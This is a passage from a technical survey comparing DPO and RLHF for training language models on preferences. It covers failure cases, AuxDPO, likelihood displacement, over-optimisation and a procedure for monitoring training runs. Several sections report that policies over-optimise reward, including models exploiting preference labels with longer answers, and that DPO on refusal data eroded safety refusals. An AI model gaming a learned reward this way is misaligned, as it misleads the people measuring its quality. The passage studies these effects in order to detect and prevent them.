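Gopalan and colleagues use 50 comparisons of A with C and 5 of each other pair. The average DPO direction is then +0.122, so DPO raises θ, which is the wrong direction. If the other two pairs are equally common, this happens whenever comparisons of A with C make up more than about 65 per cent of the total. On-policy pairs give the correct sign in this example, because at the reference policy the three pairs are equally common and their DPO terms sum to a negative number.

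The next table shows where training ends. The values of θ for DPO on fixed pairs come from Gopalan and colleagues and match β = 1. The on-policy row assumes fresh pairs at every step.

| Policy | θ | Expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly A with C | 0.40 | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| DPO, on-policy pairs | −0.87 | 2.36 | 2.15 |
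| Optimum of J | −1.00 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

A smaller β makes the failure more extreme. With the unbalanced pairs, DPO's solution is θ = 0.40/β, so at β = 0.1 the policy chooses A 98 per cent of the time and B only 0.03 per cent. Expected reward is below 2 for every positive θ.

RLHF with an accurate reward model can't fail in this way if it reaches the optimum of J. The reference policy is one of the candidates and its KL penalty is zero, so the optimum's expected reward must be at least as high as the reference policy's. Gopalan and colleagues also point out that the example has good coverage, because the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third. Good coverage therefore doesn't guarantee a good result from DPO.

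### Where on-policy pairs do not help

In the earlier example with a rare, excellent response, on-policy DPO moved in the wrong direction when only one logit could change, because the logistic function compresses large gaps. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a case in which the two gradients disagree throughout training.

This example uses the same one-parameter policy, with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, β = 1, and θ limited to between −2 and 2. The model can make C, the only bad response, rare only by strongly favouring either A or B. Doing so raises J from 8.0 at θ = 0 to 9.9 at either limit, because A and B are equally good and the KL penalty is small compared with the reward. But a policy that favours A or B also predicts that judges prefer one to the other, which they don't, so minimising the DPO loss moves θ back to zero.

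At θ = 0.5, for example, the gradient of J is +0.88, while the DPO direction with on-policy pairs is −0.04. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO with PILAF sampling also returns to θ = 0, even though PILAF is designed to align the gradients. PILAF relies on the true and implicit reward gaps being close, and no parameter setting in this example makes them close.

Gopalan and colleagues object that the example depends on a degenerate, symmetric reward. The symmetry does matter for training, because the gradient of J is also exactly zero at the reference policy, so a policy-gradient run would need sampling noise to start moving. After that, the gradient would move the policy further from the reference, whereas DPO would move it back.

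### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response in the data. The loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_w) - r_\theta(y_l) + \delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)\big).$$

Without a constraint, the offsets could fit the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = 0 \quad \text{at the reference policy.}$$

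The left side is the policy gradient with δ as the reward. The offsets can therefore absorb only the part of the reward that doesn't affect the first policy-gradient step.

In the one-parameter example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, the constraint forces A and B to have the same offset. An offset of 1.5 relative to C, together with θ = −0.5, fits all three pairs exactly. AuxDPO therefore reaches θ = −0.5 whether or not the counts are balanced, and expected reward rises to 2.20.

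That is still only halfway to the optimum of J at θ = −1. The theory behind AuxDPO assumes that β is large enough to keep the policy very close to the reference. In this regime, the log-probabilities and the expected reward are both nearly linear in the parameters, while the KL divergence is nearly quadratic. The optimum of J is then approximately

$$\theta^* \approx \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{\dagger}\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r^*(y)],$$

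with the gradient taken at the reference parameters $\theta_0$. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the policy changes when each parameter changes, and $F^{\dagger}$ is its pseudo-inverse. The formula gives −0.5/β in the example. At β = 10 this is −0.050, close to the true optimum of −0.053, but at β = 1 it misses by a factor of two. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0, AuxDPO stays at θ = 0 for any β. That is the optimum of J when β is 4 or more, but not when β is 1.

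Real DPO runs often use a β of about 0.1. At that value, even a reward gap of 1 puts the optimum far from the reference policy, so the local analysis describes the first steps of such a run better than its end.

The constraint also has a different effect in a large model. Gopalan and colleagues note that a dataset usually has far fewer pairs than the model has parameters. The gradients of the responses in the data are then probably linearly independent. If they are, only zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, the implementation replaces the exact constraint with a penalty on each batch and adds a term that rewards nonzero offsets. The offsets may then work partly as slack, letting the model fit some pairs poorly, which is a different mechanism from the one in the theory.

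In the experiments, which used Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, models trained with AuxDPO nevertheless ranked the preferred response higher more often than models trained with DPO. This held in all 12 comparisons, which covered two benchmarks and training data from either the same benchmark or UltraFeedback. The next table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's own answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

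| Training data | Before training | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 52.0% |

In a separate test, AuxDPO's advantage was especially large when only the last layer or a small set of added parameters was trained. This fits the theory, since misspecification should affect a more restricted model more. However, Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO only with other preference losses, not with RLHF, whose solution it is meant to approximate. AuxDPO also reserved about 81 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

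### DPO and RLHF with limited models

RLHF has two models that can be too restricted, the reward model and the policy. Shi and colleagues compare RLHF with DPO in each case, assuming Bradley-Terry preferences, unlimited data and exact optimisation. They measure performance by J.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express π\*** | Same result | DPO at least as good |
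| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either may be better |

The three-response example with two equally good responses illustrates both one-sided cases. If the policy has one parameter but the reward model can give each response any score, RLHF finds the best available policy and DPO leaves the policy at the reference. If instead the policy is unrestricted but the reward model has to score C midway between A and B, the best-fitting reward model gives all three the same score. RLHF then leaves the policy at the reference, while DPO reaches $\pi^*$.

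RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the reward model can express the policy's implicit rewards and no others. Online DPO can do better than either because it collects new comparisons. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and the one-parameter policy, DPO reaches a J of 15.6 with pairs from the reference and 20.3, the best value in the permitted range, with on-policy pairs. RLHF could also use new comparisons to improve its reward model.

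Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large with prompts about harmful requests, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and restricted the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the policy was restricted, and online DPO did better when only the reward model or both were restricted. The test with only the policy restricted somewhat favoured RLHF by design, because RLHF used the true reward as its reward model and so had no estimation error.

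### How many comparisons each method needs

With finite data, the comparison also depends on which is easier to learn, the reward or the policy. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study rewards that are linear in $d_R$ features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to normalisation. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences, exact optimisation, and model classes that contain the true reward and $\pi^*$. For n comparisons, the estimation errors in expected reward are of order

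$$\sqrt{d_R / n} \;\text{ for RLHF} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \;\text{ for DPO}.$$

Both methods also have an error from the KL penalty, because Nika and colleagues compare them with the policy that maximises expected reward alone.

With 100,000 comparisons, 100 reward features and β = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the error bound for RLHF is 0.03. The bound for DPO is 0.01 if the policy also has 100 features, but 1.0 if it has 10,000. RLHF therefore has the advantage when the reward is much simpler than the policy. DPO's apparent advantage with 100 policy features is less convincing. If the reward and policy classes use the same features, the two methods fit the same function and return the same policy, apart from limits on parameter size, so the difference between 0.03 and 0.01 must come from the bounds rather than the methods.

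Nika and colleagues also consider true rewards that the linear class can't express. They find that RLHF then has a constant extra error, while adjusting β can keep DPO's error shrinking. In the one-parameter example, adjusting β isn't enough when the comparisons are badly unbalanced, because DPO moves θ in the wrong direction at any β and with any amount of data.

Shi and colleagues explain why the policy can be harder to learn even when both models are the same size. A reward model scores complete responses, but a policy must choose one token at a time. The optimal probability of the next token depends on the rewards of everything that might follow it:

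$$\pi^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r^*(y)/\beta} \,\big|\, y_{\le t}\big].$$

A simple reward can require a complicated policy. One proof of this uses a task with two-token responses, in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. The policy's target for that token depends on many more features, because it also includes the value of possible second tokens. The squared error in reward gaps is of order $(k \log d)/n$ for a reward model restricted to k features, and at least of order $d/n$ for DPO.

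Finding the right k features exactly is computationally hard in general. A practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, but its guarantee is only $\sqrt{(k \log d)/n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least about d², and in that range the practical guarantee is weaker than DPO's own rate of d/n. The theorem therefore establishes a gap for an idealised reward model, but not for one that developers could easily train. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, however, Shi and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, especially with fewer comparisons.

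### Why a reward model can help when the optima coincide

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if the reward model can express exactly the rewards implicit in the policy class and the policy class contains the DPO solution. The result holds for any dataset, however small or unbalanced. The fitted reward is then DPO's implicit reward, and the policy that maximises J for that reward is the DPO policy. Labelling new responses with such a reward model can't add any information about human preferences.

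Their experiments contradict the prediction. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts. Their reward models started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same data, with just one output layer added. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries for each prompt and paired the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Online DPO clearly beat offline DPO with the same hyperparameters. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without using any new human labels.

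Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. Online training still did better than offline DPO alone when all the original pairs came from the SFT policy, so the reward model didn't need more varied data. However, the reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, both at predicting held-out preferences and at choosing the best of several new summaries.

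They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If training needs fewer examples to find simple rewards, a reward model learns more from the same labels. Reinforcement learning then need only search policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline DPO searches all policies. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at choosing among summaries as one the same size as the policy. They present this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Their proof that RLHF performs this restricted search again assumes that the policy class contains the required optimum.

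The experiments support using a separate reward model, but they don't show that a policy gradient is better than the DPO loss, because the online method also used that loss. The choice of pairs still matters despite the information argument. In the one-parameter example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, accurate labels on on-policy pairs moved the solution from θ = 0.40 to −0.87. Unlimited comparisons of the original pairs would have provided all the information about the reward that those labels did, but training on the on-policy pairs changed which errors the restricted policy made.

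The earlier check on labels, which compares reward models fitted to pairs from different samplers, also works for DPO. A developer can run DPO twice on the same pairs, doubling the weight of pairs from one source in the second run. If the two runs predict systematically different preferences on held-out pairs, the developer can repeat both with more trainable parameters. If the difference shrinks, that suggests the model's capacity was the cause, while a difference that persists is more likely to come from the labels.

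## Reading a training run for signs of disagreement

DPO training logs usually show the loss, the average gap between the two implicit rewards, and the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. All three depend only on the difference between two log-ratios, so they can improve while the model's own answers get worse. It is more informative to log the log-probability of each response separately, along with the quality of freshly sampled answers.

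### How both responses can become less likely

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w)$ and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l)$. After a small DPO step of size η on one pair, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \approx \eta\beta c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \approx \eta\beta c\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

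where c is the probability that the policy assigns to the opposite label. Subtracting the second from the first gives $\eta\beta c\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step improves the loss on the pair. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement, because the change in each response depends on the gradient of the other.

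The table gives three cases with $\eta\beta c = 0.001$.

| Length of $g_w$ | Length of $g_l$ | Cosine between them | Change in log π(y_w) | Change in log π(y_l) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 0.5 | +0.030 | −0.126 |
| 10 | 14 | 0.9 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
| 14 | 10 | 0.9 | +0.070 | +0.026 |

With lengths of 10 and 14, the preferred response loses probability once the cosine exceeds 10/14, or about 0.71. In the last row, the rejected response gains probability, which matters if the aim is to stop the model from producing it.

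Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often has the larger gradient. When they trained Mistral 7B with DPO on a summarisation dataset, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall. They also trained GPT-2 small to name the sentiment of a message, using several answer formats. The correct answer became more likely only when each answer was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative". When both answers continued with the same words, the correct one became less likely, and more so when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, but those for the shared words were close to parallel, so lowering the probability of the ending in the wrong answer also lowered it in the right one.

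Other pairs in the batch also affect how likely a preferred response becomes. Kim and colleagues found that a step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely, as expected, but that one step on a whole dataset made many preferred responses less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses.

### Where the probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". They describe it as benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

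Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-token answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |
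| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another spelling of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of No, but also Yes and Yeah |

The size of a fall is a poor indicator of its harm, because the largest fall was benign and the smallest moved probability to the opposite answer.

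A toy model shows how training on a preference for No over Never can make Yes more likely. Suppose the model's internal state is one number, and the last layer multiplies it by 1 to score Yes, by −1 for No and by −2 for Never. Raising the state widens the gap between No and Never, as intended, but it also raises the score of Yes and lowers the other two. If the probabilities of No, Never and Yes start at 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, raising the state by 1 changes them to 0.51, 0.02 and 0.47. Yuan and colleagues prove that one-token answers avoid displacement, but they assume that training changes only the last layer. In this example the internal state changes, as it does when developers train a whole model.

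The same effect can damage safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses sampled from each model before training. They always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal, and used a reward model to rank the other pairs. Training reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates fell similarly on test prompts.

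In more than 70 per cent of the pairs, both responses were refusals. If the reward depends only on whether the model refuses, a policy gradient gives such pairs no weight. DPO still fits the single recorded vote on each pair, even if that vote is arbitrary. Razin and colleagues saw similar results when they broke ties at random, which fits this explanation.

They also derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal state vectors over the tokens of the two responses. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

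$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This score has the same form as the condition for displacement, with summed states in place of gradients, and it needs only one forward pass over the dataset. In UltraFeedback, the probability of preferred responses fell more when training on subsets with higher scores, and rose when training on the lowest-scoring pairs. Edit distance, which counts differences in wording, did not predict displacement, so the GPT-2 result about shared words isn't a reliable test for ordinary data. Training on only the 5 per cent of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but keeping more brought the problem back.

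### Later measurements and Gradient-Gated DPO

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both responses also lose probability on test data. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured responses outside the pair as well. When they trained Pythia-410M, a small model, on HH-RLHF, DPO changed the average log-probabilities as follows:

- the preferred responses fell by 11.90;
- the rejected responses fell by 26.35;
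- unrelated responses fell by 27.55;
- the model's most probable outputs rose by 5.85.

A fall of 11.90 in log-probability makes a typical preferred response about 150,000 times less likely. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, it lowers the probability of each token by 11 per cent.

Mouiche and Bahi attribute the pattern to a squeezing effect that earlier work had described. Lowering the log-probability of an unlikely token raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the most probable one gains most. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, one large step against the last changes them to 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The two middle tokens lose probability even though the step was only against the last. At a position where the preferred and rejected responses share their preceding text, the preferred token's gradient cancels this effect on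 the other scores, but the cancellation is not guaranteed once the texts diverge.

Their remedy, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha(s - \tau)\big),$$

where s is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. With their settings of α = 50 and τ = 0.10, the gate is near 1 for a likely response, 0.5 when s is 0.10 and below 0.01 when s approaches zero. DPO therefore stops pushing hard against responses that are already rare. On Pythia-410M, the preferred responses rose by 1.17 and unrelated ones fell by only 1.42, while the gap between preferred and rejected log-probabilities grew by 8.48, compared with 14.45 under DPO. The gate also changes the optimum, because the loss no longer fits the ordinary implicit reward gap to the labels.

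With plain DPO on HH-RLHF, preferred responses fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, so model size alone doesn't explain how much displacement occurs.

The evidence that the gate improves answers is weaker. Language-model judges favoured the gated versions in all 32 comparisons, with win rates of 52.0 to 68.7 per cent, but each comparison used the same 30 prompts. A win rate from 30 independent judgements has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The gated versions also won with LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, where plain DPO had made the preferred responses more likely, so less displacement can't explain that improvement.

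### When a falling likelihood is harmful

It can be correct to lower the probability of a preferred response, because that response may still be worse than the policy's average. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes that pairwise labels don't show whether a fall in the preferred response's probability is good or bad, and it adds ratings of how much better one response is than the other. These ratings still don't show whether the preferred response beats the policy's average. Checking that requires scoring it on the same scale as fresh responses from the policy.

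A fall can also follow from the way developers prepare the reference policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, consider a reference policy fine-tuned on the preferred responses. If it has learned their distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[r_\theta(y_w)\big] \approx -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

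The right side is zero at the start and negative for every other policy, so any change to the policy must make the preferred responses less likely on average. In the experiments, the win rate rose at first as this average fell, then declined.

Displacement is more worrying when the preferred responses are known to be better than the model's usual output, such as verified solutions to mathematics problems or answers from a much stronger model. The refusal experiment had a different warning sign: most pairs compared nearly equal responses, and the model could easily produce the bad alternative. In either case, expected reward depends on every response that gains or loses probability. The training pairs contain very few of these responses, but fresh samples from the model show where the probability went.

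### What ranking accuracy misses

One way to measure progress is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. Chen and colleagues tracked it while training GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF. In the Pythia run they report in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the initially misranked pairs when the validation loss reached its minimum. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the gap between responses in pairs the model already ranked correctly.

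If the reference makes the rejected response $e^k$ times as likely as the preferred one, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when its DPO loss is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta k)$. At β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.693 and must fall to 0.371 when k is 8, but to 0.007 when k is 50. Long responses can easily differ by 50 in log-probability.

Higher ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee better answers either. Chen and colleagues compared it with Pythia's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, on 500 training prompts. Early in training the two rose together. Once the model's weights had moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The test loss was still falling at that point, so stopping when it began to rise would have been too late.

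Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found little or no correlation between DPO's win rate and either its loss or its implicit reward accuracy. Both measures use responses that somebody else chose, whereas win rate tests the responses the model now produces.

### Reward that peaks and then declines

In RLHF, a policy can score ever higher on a learned reward model while its true reward falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) established the usual way to study it. Researchers replace the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model and plot the policy's gold score against its KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score rises at first and then declines.

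DPO has no separate reward model, but the same pattern appeared in the 2024 study. Its experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise posts with seven values of β and three preference losses, including DPO and IPO. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. At low β, which permits a large KL divergence, most runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of an epoch and then got worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately. IPO was less prone to decline than DPO.

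A curve of the form $d(a - b \log d)$ fitted the win rates, where $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and a and b are fitted constants. It peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence for a peak than for this formula. Penalising length did not remove the decline after the peak, although models trained with DPO are well known to exploit the preference labels by giving longer answers.

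Poor coverage and unbounded implicit gaps can both contribute to the decline. Work in 2025 added a more specific account of how the restraint on the policy weakens. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, expand the loss around an implicit gap of zero. For a gap z,

$$-\log \sigma(z) \approx \log 2 - \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z^2}{8}.$$

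The linear term widens the gap, and the squared term limits how wide it gets. With on-policy pairs, the gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence. With pairs from the reference policy, the two gradients are proportional only while the policy stays close to the reference.

They illustrate this with four responses that have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and rewards of 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. For a policy trained to imitate $\pi^*$, they compare the gradients of the squared term and the KL divergence. If each response has its own logit, the cosine between the two gradients at $\pi^*$ is 0.91 for β = 1, 0.25 for β = 0.3 and −0.04 for β = 0.1. The negative cosine at β = 0.1 means that a small gradient step to reduce the squared term also slightly increases the KL divergence the term is supposed to limit.

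The 2026 papers add less. Mouiche and Bahi's measurements of unrelated responses show one form the drift can take. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the 2024 study for the rise and fall under direct methods, and notes that the original work on reward models varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit scaling law for it. Developers therefore can't yet use dataset size to predict where the peak will be, and have to find it by evaluation.

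### A monitoring procedure

These steps apply to both offline and online DPO:

1. Set aside several hundred prompts that do not appear in the preference data. Choose a judge that did not label the training pairs, because a judge that shares the labels' errors will reward the policy for learning them.
2. Save checkpoints throughout training, with several in the first quarter of the first epoch.
3. At each checkpoint, sample fresh responses to the reserved prompts. Have the judge compare them with the reference policy's responses in random order, and record their lengths.
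4. Average $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the fresh responses to estimate the KL divergence. This requires sampling from the policy itself, without a changed temperature. Plot the judge's score against the estimate.
5. Plot the average log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses separately. Add a fixed set of the reference policy's own responses, to show losses outside the pairs.
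6. If the score falls or fails to rise, estimate the cosine between the DPO direction and the policy gradient on a small batch.

With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a one-point change between checkpoints means little. Choosing the best of many checkpoints also favours those that scored well by chance, so confirming the choice requires a second set of prompts.

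| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises while both log-probabilities fall | Displacement has been benign so far | Continue, and read some of the samples |
| Score rises, then falls as KL grows | Over-optimisation | Return to the checkpoint at the peak |
| Score falls from the start while KL is small | The steps point the wrong way | Run the cosine test |
| Score stays flat while KL grows | Training changes features that the judge does not value | Compare lengths and styles |

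### The cosine test and its noise

Computing both gradients in full is expensive, but their inner product has a simpler form. Let v be the DPO direction, and let $s(y) = v \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ be the rate at which a step along v changes the log-probability of y. For a single prompt,

$$v \cdot \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(y) - b)\,s(y)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(r(y), s(y)\big).$$

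The second equality holds because s averages to zero over the policy's responses. So a DPO step raises expected reward if fresh responses with higher scores tend to gain more log-probability. A developer can estimate s by taking a very small step and recomputing the log-probabilities of the same responses. To test agreement with J, the developer can subtract the implicit reward from the judge's score. With an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient, v should be the actual parameter update.

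In the early example where the label "B over C" lowered expected reward, the log-probabilities of A, B and C change at rates of −0.4, 0.6 and −1.4 per unit step. The covariance of these rates with the rewards of 2, 1 and 0 is −0.13. A step of 0.1 should therefore lower expected reward by 0.013, which matches the fall from 1.45 to 1.44.

Distinguishing the correlation ρ between score and s from zero by two standard errors takes roughly 4/ρ² independent responses. The toy example, with a correlation of −0.38, requires about 30. A correlation of 0.1 requires 400, and one of 0.02 requires 10,000. A small batch can therefore detect strong disagreement, but confirming weak agreement takes many more responses.

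The cosine itself is harder to estimate, because noise lengthens both gradients and pulls the measured value towards zero. Suppose the random error is three times as long as the true gradient for DPO and ten times as long for the policy gradient. If the errors are independent and nearly perpendicular to everything else, a true cosine of 0.8 appears as

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{(1 + 3^2)(1 + 10^2)}} = 0.025.$$

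Computing each gradient on two separate batches corrects for this. On average, the inner product of the two DPO estimates equals the squared length of the true DPO gradient, with no contribution from noise, and the same is true for the policy gradient. If either inner product is near zero or negative, the batches are too small to give a usable cosine. Repeating the calculation on new batches shows how much uncertainty remains.

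The closest published measurements compare other gradients. Nguyen and colleagues report a cosine only for DPO's restraining term, in a problem with four responses and no sampling noise. Yuan and colleagues report cosines between the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses in language models. Neither paper gives a normal range for the angle between DPO's gradient and a policy gradient, or for the noise in that angle, so a developer has to measure the noise in each run.

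If the covariance is reliably negative, changing one part of the DPO batch at a time can help locate the cause. Relabelling the same pairs with the independent judge tests the labels, and replacing the pairs with fresh on-policy ones tests the source of the pairs. If the covariance stays negative after both changes, the remaining possible causes are compressed reward gaps and a model too restricted to fit the preferences.

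## Changing the loss or switching to a policy gradient

When fresh labels and fresh pairs don't remove the disagreement, the cause may be the logistic function in the DPO loss, which gives too little weight to large reward gaps. A squared loss avoids this and, on fresh pairs, follows the gradient of J exactly. But it needs numerical rewards, and a trainer who has those can also use a policy gradient.

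### A squared loss on reward gaps

Let the loss on a pair be half the squared difference between its true and implicit reward gaps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sq}}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(y_1, y_2) \sim \mu}\big[(\Delta^* - \Delta_\theta)^2\big].$$

If the trainer holds the pairs fixed while differentiating, the descent direction is

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{sq}} = \mathbb{E}_{(y_1, y_2) \sim \mu}\big[(\Delta^* - \Delta_\theta)\,(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y_1) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(y_2))\big].$$

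When both responses are independent draws from the current policy, the right side is the pairwise average in the earlier formula for $\nabla_\theta J$, without the factor of $1/(2\beta)$, so the descent direction is exactly $2\beta\,\nabla_\theta J$. This holds for gaps of any size, at any stage of training and for any model.

The table shows the two earlier three-response examples, recalculated at the reference policy with β = 1. In the first, the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and the probabilities are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. In the second, the rewards are 10, 1 and 0 and the probabilities are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.

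| Rewards | Source of the pairs | Cosine with the gradient of J, DPO | Cosine, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | Two draws from the policy | 0.9997 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0 | Each of the three pairs equally often | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2, 1, 0 | Only B with C | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| 10, 1, 0 | Two draws from the policy | 0.84 | 1 |

In the last row, the squared loss changes the logits of A, B and C in the direction (1.71, −0.405, −1.305). It lowers the logit of B, whose reward is below average, whereas DPO raised it. The squared loss makes no difference in the second and third rows, where the pairs come from the wrong distribution.

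The match also holds for a restricted model, as long as the pairs are sampled from the current policy. In the one-parameter example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, DPO on on-policy pairs moved θ from 0.5 towards zero at a rate of −0.04, whereas the squared loss gives a rate of +1.77, twice the gradient of J. But if the trainer minimises the squared loss on a fixed set in which all three pairs are equally common, θ ends at zero, just as it does under DPO.

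With fresh pairs, changing to this loss is the same as switching to a policy gradient, because the sampled update matches that of REINFORCE with the other response's score as the baseline. The loss form is useful when the samples are old, because the loss still has a minimum when its gradient no longer matches that of J.

Large gaps also make the squared loss sensitive to scoring errors. If a faulty score creates a gap of 50, the pair's coefficient at the reference policy is 50, while DPO's coefficient there is at most 0.5.

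### With preference labels only

A vote doesn't show how large the reward gap is. The squared loss can still use votes if the target is +½ when the judge prefers $y_1$ and −½ when the judge prefers $y_2$, which is the loss that IPO uses. If a share p of judges prefers $y_1$, the average target is p − ½ and the average coefficient is

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} - \Delta_\theta.$$

With on-policy pairs, IPO's descent direction is again 2β times a policy gradient, but the reward is W(y), the probability that a judge prefers y to a fresh response from a frozen copy of the policy. Online IPO therefore follows the gradient of a regularised win rate, which is the average of W minus β times the KL divergence.

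At the reference policy the implicit gap is zero, so the coefficient is p − ½ for both IPO and DPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first step of online IPO is therefore identical to the first step of online DPO, and in the example with rewards of 10, 1 and 0 it also raises B's probability. Later steps differ because IPO subtracts the implicit gap from p − ½, while DPO subtracts $\sigma(\Delta_\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. At an implicit gap of 1, IPO subtracts 1 and DPO subtracts 0.23. IPO's squared loss is also easier to analyse. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* gives an explicit formula for IPO's optimal policy under any sampler, but generally only an implicit condition for DPO's.

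A developer with many votes on each pair could estimate the true gap as the log-odds of the vote share. With 100 votes and a true gap of 1, the standard error is about 0.2. The estimate is infinite when the votes are unanimous, so this works only for pairs on which judges disagree fairly often.

### Squared losses on old and new samples

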